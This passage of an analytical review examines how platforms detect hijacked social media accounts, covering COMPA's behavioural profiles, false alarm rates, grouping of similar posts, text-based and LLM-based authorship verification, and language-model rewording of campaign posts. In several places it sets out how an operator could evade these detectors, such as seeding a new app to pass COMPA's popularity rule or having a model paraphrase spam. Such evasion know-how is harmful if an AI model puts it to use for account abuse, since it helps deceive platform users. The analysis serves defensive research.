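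The paper's clock times are also wrong. It gives 10.07 UTC for the AP tweet, which would be early morning in New York, but news reports put the tweet just after 1 p.m. there, or 10 a.m. in California, where COMPA's developers had worked. The paper also gives 23.24 UTC for the Fox News tweet and calls this the middle of the night, but 23.24 UTC was early evening in Washington. If 23.24 was Californian time, it was 2.24 a.m. in Washington. The error probably didn't affect the scores, as long as COMPA used the same clock for the profile and the new post.

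The uncertainty about missing links matters more because the AP tweet had no link, mention or hashtag, and under the printed rule all three would score 0. The hour and language matched too, so only the app could have raised the score under that rule, by at most 3.3 of a possible 7.51. A threshold low enough to catch that tweet would also have flagged any post from an app the account had never used before. If COMPA did give points for the missing link, the tweet would have scored higher, but the paper doesn't explain how it calculated those points.

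COMPA caught all four hijackings because the researchers had set its threshold to catch them. They report that they used the four incidents as ground truth for this setting and then counted false positives on other posts. The false positive count is a real result, but the perfect detection rate isn't evidence that COMPA would catch a fifth hijacking. A fairer test would have set the threshold using three of the incidents, tried it on the fourth, and repeated this with each incident left out in turn.

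The 2013 paper contains slightly better evidence. The team compared the Fox News tweets with that account's profile before it studied the later incidents that it used to set the threshold. Every feature except language deviated significantly, but this is a single success on a message that departed from the account's habits in almost every way.

### A hijacking that never happened

On 21 July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve strange tweets in a row and then said it had been having problems with its account. News sites reported a hijacking, which seemed plausible because intruders had recently taken over the accounts of Burger King and Jeep. Three days later Chipotle admitted that it had faked the hijacking for publicity.

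COMPA didn't flag Chipotle's tweets. They mentioned no other users, which was unusual for the company, but everything else fitted its profile, including the app they were sent from, SocialEngage, which Chipotle almost always used. COMPA also didn't flag a hijacking that MTV staged. The researchers couldn't test a third staged hijacking, by the television channel BET, because they had only a random 10% of tweets.

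These results are useful because the threshold was set without either company's tweets. The wording of Chipotle's tweets was odd enough to fool journalists, but COMPA's score reflected only that the company's usual app had sent them in the usual language at a usual time. A real intruder who posted the same words through Chipotle's SocialEngage account would have received the same score. An attack through a connected app, like the one on TwitterCounter in 2017, could also go unnoticed if the organisation had often posted through that app before.

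### How consistent are prominent accounts?

A company with a social media team might post more regularly than a private person. To check this, Egele and colleagues found 78 Twitter accounts matching the most popular websites overall and in each of 16 categories. They then compared each account's latest 100 tweets with its profile, using the threshold that caught the four hijackings.

| Violations in 100 tweets | Number of accounts | Examples |
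|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | AP, Reuters, *The New York Times*, Skype |
| 1 or 2 | 20 | Yahoo News, Amazon, BBC News |
| 3 to 10 | 19 | Google, CNN, Netflix |
| 12 to 15 | 6 | Microsoft, PayPal, Wikipedia |
| 28 to 47 | 5 | WordPress, Ask.com, Booking.com, Twitter, *The Guardian* |

*The Guardian* came last with 47. The researchers suspect that several people ran such accounts, each with a favourite app and a slightly different style, and they say COMPA can't handle this. This is a serious gap because many organisations share an account among staff. A profile of *The Guardian*'s account describes a group of people, so one more person with different habits doesn't stand out much.

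The paper concludes that prominent accounts behave considerably more consistently than ordinary ones. Most of them do, with a median of 2% of posts violating the account's profile, compared with 4% of posts from ordinary accounts. But the average for the 78 prominent accounts was higher, at 5.4% (425 violations in 7,800 tweets), and five accounts produced almost half of the violations. A company's fame is therefore a poor guide to whether COMPA will work on its account, and the platform would have to test each account first.

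The figures may also make COMPA look slightly better than it is. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers left the 100 tweets out when they built the profiles. If they didn't, each tweet was partly compared with itself, and any site it linked to would already have counted as familiar. An account with no violations in 100 tweets also doesn't necessarily have a violation rate of zero. If 3% of its posts violated the profile in the long run, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

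Nobody had reported any hijackings of these accounts apart from the four incidents. If all 425 violations were false alarms, adding the four real hijackings would bring the total to 429 alerts, fewer than 1% of them correct. The method might still suit a news agency like AP, because AP's own 100 tweets caused no alarms and an editor could easily confirm an occasional unusual post.

The researchers say COMPA could have detected the false messages before they were posted, but only the platform could have done that, by scoring each post and holding back the suspicious ones. An outside program sees a tweet only after publication, and in AP's case the trading programs needed only seconds to react. Holding back posts would also delay news organisations. At *The Guardian*'s rate, almost half of its tweets would have waited for someone to approve them.

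### Testing without real hijackings

Four incidents are too few to measure how often a detector misses a takeover, and real examples are hard to find. *Evaluating Algorithms for Detection of Compromised Social Media User Accounts* (Trang, Johansson and Rosell, 2015) proposes making artificial ones by picking two genuine accounts at random and swapping all their posts after a certain number. Each account then begins with one person's posts and continues with another's. The paper uses this method to evaluate a modified version of COMPA.

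Swapping lets researchers create as many examples as they like, and they know exactly which post was the first by the new author. They can therefore measure whether a detector finds the change and how quickly it does so.

Results on swapped accounts are best read as a measure of how well a detector can tell two random users apart, because an ordinary user is not much like a hijacker. A spammer who posts diet-pill links through a strange app should be easier to detect than a second ordinary person who uses the same iPhone app as the owner, while an intruder who deliberately imitates the owner should be harder. The swap also represents a full takeover, so researchers would have to mix the two people's posts to simulate shared control.

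### Could an intruder copy the owner's habits?

An intruder who knows how COMPA works could try to post like the owner. Egele and colleagues accept that someone who knows the account's history can easily copy several features. The intruder can post at the owner's usual hour, write in the owner's usual language, use a familiar hashtag and mention the owner's friends.

They argue that the other two, the posting app and the links, are much harder to match. Twitter added the name of the posting app to each tweet, so an intruder couldn't just type in a false one. To post from the iPhone app, they say, an attacker would need to control a real iPhone and log in to each victim's account with it. To match the links, an attacker would have to put a malicious page on a site the victim had linked to before, which would mean breaking into a different set of sites for each victim.

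They also argue that imitating the owners' habits would be difficult on a large scale. A spammer with thousands of accounts would have to download every owner's history, and the platforms limited how fast anyone could do that. The researchers had run into the same limits and needed special permission from Twitter. The spammer would also have to delay posts until each owner's usual hour, which would give the platform more time to react. The accounts couldn't all push one hashtag either, because most of the owners would never have used it.

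This reply is fairly convincing for mass spam in 2011. COMPA only has to make imitation more work than a few clicks on an advertisement are worth. But the claim about the app looks weaker now. The operators who faked Turkish trends evidently didn't find it too much work to post through Twitter's official apps, and any owner who normally used the same app would have had a matching profile.

Writing suitable posts also takes less work than it did in 2013, when somebody had to compose a separate message for each victim. A language model can now produce thousands of these messages from the owners' past posts. Download limits are also less of an obstacle to an intruder with full control of an account, who can read the owner's posts from inside it.

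The argument about attackers' effort hardly applies to a single valuable account. Egele and colleagues concede that attacks on individuals or small groups are harder to detect, although they expect that similar profiles could help. Someone who wanted to move the stock market could easily spend an hour reading AP's tweets. A link to any genuine story on AP's website would have made the false report fit AP's profile better, because COMPA records only the site and not the page. The main remaining clue would have been the app used to post the tweet. To remove that clue, the hijackers would have needed access to AP's SocialFlow account, which they might have obtained by the same kind of phishing.

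The AP tweet was easy to flag partly because the hijackers didn't try to imitate the agency, and they had no reason to because nobody was checking. A platform that announced such checks for news organisations would probably face more careful intruders. It could then check information that outsiders never see, such as the internet address and browser behind each post, which Egele and colleagues suggest adding to the profile. An intruder can learn the owner's posting hours and favourite hashtags by reading the account, but not which computer the owner normally uses.

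## How can a takeover be told from an ordinary change of habit?

People buy new phones, travel, and try new apps, and any of these can make a post differ from the person's earlier ones. COMPA's anomaly score doesn't distinguish such changes from a takeover, so for ordinary users it produces too many false alarms to be useful on its own. COMPA therefore also checks whether many accounts have departed from their usual behavior at about the same time and with similar posts.

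### The false alarms

Egele and colleagues measured how often ordinary posts break a profile by taking the latest tweet from Twitter's public stream every minute for 44 days and comparing it with its author's past behaviour. Of 64,368 tweets, 2,606 (4%) broke the profile. Well-known apps that publish ready-made messages sent 415 of these. The researchers read the other 2,191 and found no malicious activity that COMPA had missed.

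An error rate of 4% sounds low, but in the main experiment the stream carried tweets from more than 500,000 users an hour. One tweet from each would have set off about 20,000 false alarms every hour. The share of alarms that would be right depends on how many of the users have been hijacked, which nobody knew. The rates in this table are assumptions, as is the generous idea that COMPA catches every real case:

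| Assumed share of users hijacked | Real cases per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 19,800 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 19,980 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 19,998 | 0.25% |

COMPA's later results suggest a rate between the last two rows. It flagged about 343,000 accounts in 92 days (155 an hour), or about 3 in every 10,000 users. At that rate, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct, although the true rate may have been higher because COMPA couldn't check everyone. The stream contained only a tenth of public tweets, so Twitter itself would have had to check about 150 million a day and deal with 6 million false alarms.

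The 4% is a false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent posts that raise an alarm. In the 2015 version of the paper, Egele and colleagues rightly say it is far too high for practical use, but they mislabel it a "base false discovery rate". A false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, which is between 80% and 99.75% in the table.

### Many accounts with one message

Someone who hijacks a thousand accounts usually wants them all to advertise the same thing, while people whose habits change for ordinary reasons, such as buying a new phone, don't all start posting the same sentence. COMPA therefore groups similar posts and counts how many in each group depart from their authors' usual behavior.

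COMPA treats two posts as similar if they share four consecutive words, so "I lost 20 pounds in a month" matches "My sister lost 20 pounds in June". It can also group posts that link to the same web address. It ignores anything after a question mark in the address, where spammers often put a different tracking code for each post. It skips YouTube and Facebook links, because those sites used that part of the address to identify the video or page. COMPA doesn't expand shortened links, so two different short links to the same shop don't match.

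On Twitter, COMPA compared posts from the same hour and required at least ten similar ones. Ten posts in a 10% sample correspond to roughly 100 on all of Twitter.

Similar wording isn't suspicious in itself, since people send one another the same birthday wishes every day. A group becomes suspicious when the share of its posts that break their profiles is greater than

th(n) = max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n),

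where n is the number of posts in the group. The required share falls as the group grows, but never below 10%:

| Posts in the group | 0.82 − 0.005n | Threshold | Posts that must break their profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 77% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 32% | 33 |
| 150 | 0.07 | 10% | 16 |

If every innocent post had an independent 4% chance of not matching its account's profile, the chance of eight or more mismatches in a group of ten would be about three in 10 billion. For 16 or more out of 150, it would be about 1 in 2,700. Grouping posts therefore makes a weak test much stronger, as long as innocent people change their habits independently of one another.

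Under this formula, adding normal posts to a group can cause COMPA to flag it. The number of posts that must deviate from their accounts' profiles before COMPA flags the group rises to 34 for a group of 82, then falls to 15 for a group of 144. Suppose 20 posts in a group of 82 deviate. That is 24%, well below the threshold of 41%, so COMPA does not flag the group. If 68 more people then use the same phrase in posts that fit their profiles, the share drops to 13%, but the threshold drops to 10%. COMPA now flags all 150 accounts as compromised, including the 130 whose posts looked normal.

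### Apps that write their users' posts

Legitimate users sometimes change their habits at the same time. For example, the running app Nike+ and the location app Foursquare posted ready-made messages for their users. A new user's first such message came from an app the account had not posted from before and closely resembled other users' messages, so a popular app's new users could look like victims of a hijacking campaign.

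To recognise these apps, COMPA compares a random selection of each app's messages. It uses the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on how many single-character changes would turn one text into another, and runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. An average above 0.35 means that the app probably posts from a template. COMPA then gives the app a popularity score:

popularity = (accounts that used the app before its first profile violation) × (seconds from the app's first observed post to that violation)

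If the score is above one million, COMPA assumes the app is harmless and ignores the group. Twelve accounts that used an app for one day without a violation would give it a score of 12 × 86,400, or 1,036,800. So an operator could register a dozen accounts, have them post harmless messages through a new app for a day or so, and then use the app on stolen accounts. Egele and colleagues found that malicious apps had very low scores, but the people behind those apps presumably didn't know about the rule.

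### What COMPA found

The team ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from 13 May to 12 August 2011, and on 106 million Facebook posts from five regional networks, written between September 2007 and July 2009.

| | Twitter, similar text | Twitter, same link | Facebook, similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 374,920 | 14,548 | 48,586 |
| Groups flagged | 9,362 | 1,236 | 671 |
| Accounts flagged | 343,229 | 54,907 | 11,499 |
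| Accounts judged to be wrongly flagged | 12,382 (3.6%) | 2,141 (3.9%) | 412 (3.6%) |

Both versions of the paper give a total of 383,613 compromised Twitter accounts. That figure is the sum of the two Twitter columns minus the errors, so it double-counts any account that both methods flagged. Even if the error rates are correct, the number of different accounts could be between about 331,000 and 384,000.

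COMPA's 3.6% on Facebook was measured with a hand-picked list of exceptions. A few popular apps caused many false positives, so the researchers removed the six most popular, including the game *Mafia Wars*, before the final run. They argue that a platform could easily keep such a list, since six apps in almost two years is about three a year.

COMPA also caught a scam that promised free petrol cards and gave only a telephone number, which a blacklist of web addresses would have missed.

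### Was only 3.6% of it wrong?

The researchers checked the flagged Twitter groups by hand because they couldn't ask the owners of all 343,229 accounts whether they had been hijacked. They merged 7,899 groups with nearly identical messages into 496 longer campaigns and read some of the accounts in each. They checked the remaining 1,463 groups one by one. They couldn't confirm a hijacking in 377 groups, which contained 12,382 accounts.

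The 3.6% figure is an error rate for groups, converted into accounts. It assumes that every account in a malicious campaign had been hijacked. But COMPA flags a large group when little more than a tenth of its posts are out of character, and some of the other accounts may have belonged to people who were quoting the scam or warning their friends about it. The true share of wrongly flagged accounts is therefore probably higher. The researchers were strict in one respect, counting groups in non-Latin alphabets as errors.

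Later deletions of the posts support the general result. Three months after the experiment, only 24% of the flagged tweets were still online, compared with 82% of a sample from groups that COMPA had cleared. Yet 96% of the flagged accounts still existed, and Twitter had suspended only 0.6% of them. One would expect to find deleted posts on surviving accounts after a hijacking, but people who regretted joining a free-follower scheme might also have deleted its advertisements.

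The researchers also looked for fake accounts among those flagged by running a separate spam-account detector on 94,272 of them. They read the 152 it picked out and concluded that 52 were fake. That is a tiny share, but it leaves out any fake accounts the spam-account detector missed.

### How many takeovers did it miss?

The 2015 paper says that COMPA misses roughly 4% of compromised accounts and cites the 2013 paper for the analysis, but the 2013 paper contains no such figure. The number may come from a test in which 4% of random tweets didn't fit their accounts' profiles, but those were mostly false alarms. The test couldn't have measured the miss rate, because the researchers read only those tweets and not the 61,762 that fitted.

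In a better test, the 2013 paper's researchers checked 2.4 million links tweeted in one day against five blacklists of dangerous sites. Only 79 tweets contained a blacklisted link. Twenty came from accounts that the spam-account detector classed as fake. Another 18 linked to popular news sites and blogs, which the researchers thought had been blacklisted by mistake or hacked after the tweet. That left 41 tweets from accounts that appeared to be hijacked.

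Of these 41 tweets, 33 did not fit their accounts' profiles. Seven of the other eight had links similar to those in the 33, so COMPA could have detected them by grouping them with those tweets. The last one, which advertised a phishing page, fitted its owner's profile and had no such link. By this count, COMPA would have missed one of the 41 tweets, or about 2%.

In the actual run, however, COMPA flagged none of these tweets. It checked the largest groups first each hour and reached Twitter's download limit before it got to the small groups containing them. The 2% is therefore a prediction for COMPA with unlimited access, based on very few tweets. A more useful result may be that 8 of the 41 tweets, about a fifth, looked normal for the accounts that posted them.

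Grouping similar posts helps most when a message spreads widely. The researchers simulated a Twitter worm from 2010 that posted itself from the account of anyone who moved the mouse over an infected tweet. They kept the hour and app of real tweets and replaced only the text, so those two features gave COMPA no special help. It detected the outbreak after 20 minutes, when the worm had reached 2,256 accounts. COMPA flags a group that large if only 226 of its posts are out of character.

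### What grouping gives up

COMPA can't use grouping to detect a single hijacked account. If a former partner posts insults from someone's account, or a thief uses it to ask friends for money, nine other accounts are unlikely to post the same words within the hour. The team relied on the score alone for prominent accounts, but this doesn't work for most people because it would flag one ordinary post in 25. A platform could ask the user "Was this you?" after each flagged post, but Twitter would have had to send millions of these messages a day.

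Grouping also fails if the operator words every post differently. Egele and colleagues acknowledged this in 2013 and suggested comparing texts more flexibly, or comparing the pages that links finally lead to.

### Do language models defeat grouping?

A language model can now reword a message for every account at almost no cost. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well detectors handle such rewording in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast to subscribers. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to one.

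The results below are AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same words | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same moment | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words and word pairs | Reworded, but with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded, with no distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
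| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel per day | 1.00 | One vague post per channel per day | 0.87–0.94 |

Shared links also identified the campaigns perfectly, but only when the posts contained links. The test didn't include COMPA's rule of four shared words. That rule would probably work better than searching for identical text, but it would miss paraphrases such as "I lost 20 pounds in a month" and "Down nine kilos since June", which have no words in common.

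To compare meanings, a program converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. This worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The method was much less useful for quiet campaigns than the AUC suggests. With one vague post a day, the ten most suspicious channels included, on average, one campaign channel at best. In the hardest case, a cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the campaign also flagged 17% of innocent channels, many of which relayed the same news reports. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but none of the Israeli ones.

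COMPA's profile check might help with this problem, because relaying a news agency report is normal for a channel that has always done so but a change of habit for a hijacked account that suddenly starts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis couldn't test this, because their campaign channels were new and had no earlier owner.

The problem may get worse as ordinary users also write with language models. In a simulated Telegram, a model wrote the innocent channels' posts too. Those channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones, and comparing the meanings of posts was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6. This is an extreme case, since a single model wrote every channel's posts.

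Not all operators use these methods. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, found 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly posted messages that other accounts also posted between May 2024 and March 2026. One message appeared 65.6 million times. Only 2,327 of the copies matched exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, usernames and spaces, so simple cleaning was enough to reveal the other copies. X had suspended 97% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked.

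That study shows that repetition is still common, but not how many operators avoid it, because a search for repeated text can't find them. The search would also miss most hijacked accounts. The study counted only accounts that posted repeated messages at least half the time, and an owner's years of normal posts would usually outnumber the intruder's.

Other researchers expect more evasion. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns of AI-run accounts that vary their tone, content and timing while pursuing a shared goal, though this is a prediction.

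### Signals that don't depend on wording

Accounts run by one operator may repost the same messages, reply to the same people or share the same pictures, even if they word their own posts differently. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a system that links accounts by shared retweets, hashtags, web addresses and images as well as by text. It treats near-identical images, such as watermarked copies, as the same image.

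Timing is harder to use, because an operator can evade a fixed window such as COMPA's hour by waiting 61 minutes between posts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with a weight that shrinks gradually as the gap between two matching actions grows. It also analyses each type of action separately, so that an operator can't hide coordinated hashtags among thousands of random likes.

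Even a perfect method would miss some groups. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated how strong a signal has to be before anyone can distinguish coordination from coincidence. For each pair of accounts, they estimate how likely the timing of their shared actions would be if the two acted independently. They convert this into a score that averages 0 for independent pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. The signal strength, μ, is the average score within the coordinated group. For a small group of k accounts among n, no method can detect the group reliably if μ is below about

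√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

The practical methods in the paper need a stronger signal, of about √n / (k − 1), because checking every possible group would take far too long. Among 10,000 accounts, the two limits are:

| Accounts in the group | No method is reliable below | Practical methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |

The researchers measured seven types of signal in 26 known influence operations, including shared hashtags, links, replies and reposts. The average strength depended on what they counted as coincidence. It was 0.37 when they allowed for many people reacting at once to a popular post, and 3.43 when they made hardly any allowance for normal habits. Even at 3.43, practical methods would miss a group of ten among 10,000 accounts.

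The same study found tightly connected clusters almost everywhere, including in data where the cluster wasn't the operation. In six cases where the theory predicted that detection was impossible, the methods always found a cluster denser than expected by chance, but it never matched the real operation better than a random selection would. A platform that finds a dense cluster therefore still has to show that the cluster's members did something unusual.

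A detector can also use a single account's behaviour instead of its wording. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency with ordinary users. A detector based on the order in which each account started threads, commented and replied scored 94.9% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 91.2% for one based on the text.

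In simulated hijackings, an account behaved like an ordinary user at first and like one of the Russian accounts later. When the owner's activity made up 10% of the history, the behavioural detector scored 90.1% and the text detector 88.1%. The behavioural detector's advantage disappeared when the owner's activity made up half of the history, with scores of 86.1% and 86.6%. Both detectors judged the whole history at once, so the owner's normal activity made the intruder's harder to detect.

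## Can writing style show that someone else is posting?

An intruder who posts from the owner's usual app at the usual hour may still write about different subjects in different words. COMPA made little use of these differences because it recorded only the language and hashtags of a post's text. It therefore recorded the same text features for an English post about diet pills as for one about a friend's wedding if neither had a hashtag. Detectors that analyse the full text can tell two randomly chosen people apart fairly well if each has written hundreds of posts. They do much worse when the intruder has written only a few, and much of their success comes from detecting a change of subject rather than a change of writer.

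### Measuring a change of vocabulary

Seyler, Li and Zhai (2018), in *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis*, start from the premise that a hijacker's choice of words differs measurably from the owner's. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick two dates at random in the account's history. Treat the posts between them as the intruder's and all the others as the owner's.
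2. Count how often each word occurs in the two sets of posts, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. Calculate how far the two sets of probabilities diverge.
4. Repeat this with new dates, 50 times in all.
5. Give the highest, lowest and average divergence, and the variance, to a support vector machine, which decides whether the account is compromised.

The dates are random because nobody knows whether or when a takeover happened. Most will be wrong, but in a hijacked account even a wrong date often puts more of the intruder's posts on one side than the other, which raises the average.

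The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w)),

where P(w) is the probability of the word w in one set of posts, Q(w) is its probability in the other, and the sum covers every word that occurs in either. The result is 0 if the two sets use all words equally often, and it grows as they differ. A word that never occurs in the second set would make Q(w) zero, and the formula would then divide by zero. Seyler and colleagues avoid this by adding one to every count.

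Suppose an account uses only four words. The suspected period (P) contains six words and the rest of the history (Q) contains 16. After adding one to each count, the totals are 10 and 20:

| Word | Count in the rest | Q | Count in the suspected period | P | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| pub | 6 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| free | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
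| pills | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| **Total** | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1 | **0.78** |

If the six words had been "match" three times, "pub" twice and "free" once, the divergence would have been only 0.07. But the formula depends only on which words occur and how often, so an owner who went on a diet and wrote about free pills would also score 0.78. The method measures vocabulary, which depends on subject at least as much as on style.

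In a trial on 495 accounts, the average divergence was about 0.1 higher in the compromised ones. In some, but not all, of the compromised accounts, the split with the greatest divergence matched the actual takeover, so the method might also help to date a hijacking.

### Takeovers made by splicing

The takeovers in these tests were artificial because no public collection of hijacked accounts with their full text existed. Seyler and colleagues took 99,912 very active accounts from a large Twitter dataset and chose about half at random. In each chosen account, they replaced a run of consecutive posts with the same number of posts by another random user.

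The accounts averaged about 1,300 posts each. The results below come from *Semantic Text Analysis for Detection of Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2020), the published version of the study, except for the share of wrongly flagged accounts, which is calculated from the paper's precision and recall. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Posts replaced | Number in an average account | Accuracy | Compromised accounts found | Untouched accounts wrongly flagged |
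|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 650 | 80% | 68% | 8% |
| 25% | 320 | 75% | 63% | 14% |
| 10% | 130 | 65% | 56% | 25% |
| 5% | 65 | 59% | 52% | 35% |

Adding Doc2Vec, which turns all of an account's text into a list of numbers, raised accuracy to 87% in the easiest test but only to 62% in the hardest.

Many real takeovers involve far fewer posts than the hardest test, in which the intruder wrote 5% of the account's posts, or about 65, and the method did little better than guessing. The diet-pill hijackers of 2013 posted only two or three spam tweets per victim. Half of all victims that year had posted fewer than 200 times, and the intruder's share of such an account might be about 1%.

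Some of the spliced pairs may also have been very easy to tell apart, because the replacement posts came from a random stranger and the papers don't mention matching the two users by language or interests. As with the swapped accounts that Trang and colleagues proposed, the scores measure how well a detector separates two ordinary users, not how often it would catch a real hijacker.

Seyler and colleagues argue that any bias from the simulation "is unlikely to affect our conclusions", because they tested every method on the same data, but their comparison with COMPA gives good reason to doubt this. When the replaced share varied randomly between 5% and 50%, the vocabulary method reached an accuracy of 74% and COMPA only 62%. But the researchers could rebuild only the parts of COMPA that their dataset supported, which excluded the posting app, COMPA's most heavily weighted feature. They also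 averaged COMPA's scores over all of an account's posts, although COMPA was designed to judge each new post separately. Because the simulated intruders were ordinary users, they had no particular reason to link to strange sites or mention strangers, as spammers do.

Combining the two methods gave 75%, and adding every other feature the team tried gave 81%. The results show that vocabulary provides information that posting hours, links and hashtags don't provide. They don't show that using vocabulary works better than the original version of COMPA.

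The team also trained the classifier on spliced accounts and ran it on about 30,000 accounts that they had left alone. They then read the 20 it rated most likely to be compromised:

| What the researchers found | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 7 |
| News accounts | 5 |
| Spam accounts | 4 |
| Bots that retweet others | 2 |
| Compromised | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Only one of the 20 accounts appeared to have been hijacked. After chatting about general topics, it posted nearly the same message hundreds of times with brief pauses, addressing one user after another, and then returned to its old subjects. The link-shortening service had marked the links as suspicious, and the researchers concluded that a hacker had taken over a real user's account to get people to click them. A simple check for repeated posts would also have found this account. Most of the other 19 accounts varied their vocabulary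 for reasons unrelated to hijacking, as a news account does whenever the news changes.

### Comparing one post with another

Authorship verification means deciding from the text alone whether two pieces of writing have the same author. Ideally, it relies on habits that persist when the subject changes, such as how a writer punctuates and uses small words like "but" and "of".

*Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (Farazmanesh, Foroutan and Bidgoly, 2022) tests the method on real hijackings. The program compares each new tweet with the last one the owner wrote. It passes both through LSTMs, neural networks that process words in order and retain information from earlier ones, and a classifier then decides whether the same person wrote both. The program was right 89% of the time without any behavioural profile, but it also used hashtags and links, so the result doesn't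 come from writing style alone.

The data came from just 20 accounts, ten of whose owners had said they were hacked. The researchers labelled the 86,347 tweets by hand. Because these tweets contain the work of perhaps ten intruders, one unusually obvious spammer could change the result considerably. The accounts averaged more than 4,300 tweets each, so they are a poor test of the paper's claim that the method suits people who seldom post.

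An accuracy of 89% would be too low for a platform where takeovers are rare. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for owners and intruders. If the program was wrong equally often about both, it would flag 11% of innocent posts, nearly three times COMPA's rate of 4%, which was already too high. At that rate, if one post in 1,000 came from a hijacker, fewer than one in 100 flagged posts would be a hijacker's.

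Comparing only two posts also means that one missed detection can lead to more errors. If the program misses the intruder's first tweet, it treats that tweet as the owner's latest post. The intruder's second tweet would then match it, and if the owner is also still posting, the owner's next tweet might be flagged.

A longer sample of the owner's writing would help, but not every owner has one. Farazmanesh and colleagues describe an earlier system that built a style profile for each of 1,000 users and reached 93% accuracy, but they say it would raise many false alarms for people who post infrequently. Short and varied texts have also been a problem for authorship verification in general. *Keep It Private* (2024) describes a 2022 competition with texts of different kinds and lengths, where many entries did worse than a basic program that compared short sequences of letters.

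### New writer or new subject?

More recent language models do better on short posts. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave several models 20 older tweets by one user and asked which of 40 newer ones were by the same person (half were). GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.5 out of 100. It scored 85 on tweets written since January 2024, after its training data ended, so its results probably didn't depend on memorized tweets.

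The researchers also varied where the other 20 tweets came from:

| Source of the other tweets | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 93–95 | 84–87 | 86–87 |
| The user's followers | 74–87 | 69–80 | 72–76 |
| Users writing about similar topics | 76–83 | 57–72 | 56–70 |

The ranges cover three groups of users, from a random sample to the most active. All three models did much worse when the other people wrote about similar topics, which suggests that they had relied heavily on the subject. Using random strangers as intruders, as Seyler and colleagues did, can therefore make a model's scores much higher.

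A change of subject can be a good reason to investigate an account, such as when one that has always discussed football starts to promote diet pills. But people also post about new subjects when they have children, change jobs or follow elections, and a detector that depends on subjects will flag some of them. It will also miss an intruder who posts propaganda from the account of someone who already writes about politics.

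*GerAV* (2026), a German-language test of authorship verification, reports that a smaller open model trained for the task beat GPT-5 by about three percentage points. A platform could run such a model on its own computers instead of using a general-purpose chatbot, so it wouldn't have to send users' posts to another company.

### Owners who write with AI

Someone who has always written their own posts may start asking a chatbot to write them. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in one of the experiments in *Catch Me If You Can?*. They gave language models a summary of a text a real person had written and asked for a full version, either with five samples of that person's writing or with none. Verification programs then compared the result with the original.

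The version without samples resembles an owner who jots down the main points and lets a chatbot do the rest. The last two columns show how often the programs accepted the AI's text as the person's own:

| Kind of writing | Programs' accuracy on human writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 89% | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 89% | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 88% | 49–57% | 50–66% |
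| Blogs | 91% | 8–10% | 17–21% |

For blogs, the programs classified about nine in ten texts from the no-samples version as someone else's writing. A blogger who switched to a chatbot would therefore look very much like the victim of a takeover. The problem almost disappears for news and email, perhaps partly because each AI text had the same content as the original it was compared with.

Checking whether a post is AI-written wouldn't show who posted it. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, recognised at least 95% of the texts from the no-samples version as AI-written, but an owner and an intruder can use the same chatbot. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) points out that some people may also use language models to disguise their style for privacy. The platform would need a fresh sample of the owner's AI-assisted writing and would have to be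 sure that the owner had posted it.

### Can a language model imitate the owner?

Long before chatbots, people fooled some authorship-identification programs by imitating another writer's style. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which people read 2,500 words by the novelist Cormac McCarthy and then described their own day in his style. Two kinds of these programs identified McCarthy as the author about half the time. His style is unusually distinctive, though, and most people's styles are harder to identify.

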